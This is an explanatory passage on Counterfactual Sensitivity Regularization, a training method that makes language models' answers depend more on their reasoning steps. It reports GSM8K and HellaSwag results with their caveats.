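In one example, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons for 2 dollars each, so the correct reasoning ends with 20 − 8 = 12. When the researchers changed the minus sign to a plus, a model with ordinary fine-tuning still answered 12, but one trained with the new method answered 28.

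With the training change, faulty reasoning changed the answer on 85.1% of correctly answered GSM8K questions, up from 22.4%. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%, and training took 8.7% more computation. Another version of the paper gives a starting share of 15.7% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the exact size of the gain is unclear.

These percentages aren't comparable with CFR. The question about Jessie hasn't changed, so the correct answer is still 12. A model that corrected the faulty step would count as less sensitive. The measure also counts any new answer as a success, whether or not it follows from the altered step.

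To follow an edited question, a model must base its reasoning steps on the new premises and its answer on those steps. Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization only makes the answer depend more on the steps. In the altered ants puzzle, some models wrote steps that relied on the old premise, so they would still have answered 3/4 if their answers had depended more closely on those steps.

Akter and colleagues found that much of the sensitivity carried over to types of alteration not used in training, where faulty reasoning changed 64% to 76% of the model's answers. The variety of the training alterations also mattered. With a fixed set of operator swaps, the GSM8K figure reached only 71.3%, and they warn that a model can learn to recognise such swaps without following the logic.

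A small trial came closer to changing a premise. It used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. The researchers replaced verbs in the scene with their opposites, such as "enters" with "exits", and penalised the model for keeping the same choice. The share of changed choices rose from 12.1% to 37.5%, while accuracy fell from 85.3% to 84.5%. But reversing a verb doesn't always make a different ending correct, so some of the additional changes may have been mistakes.
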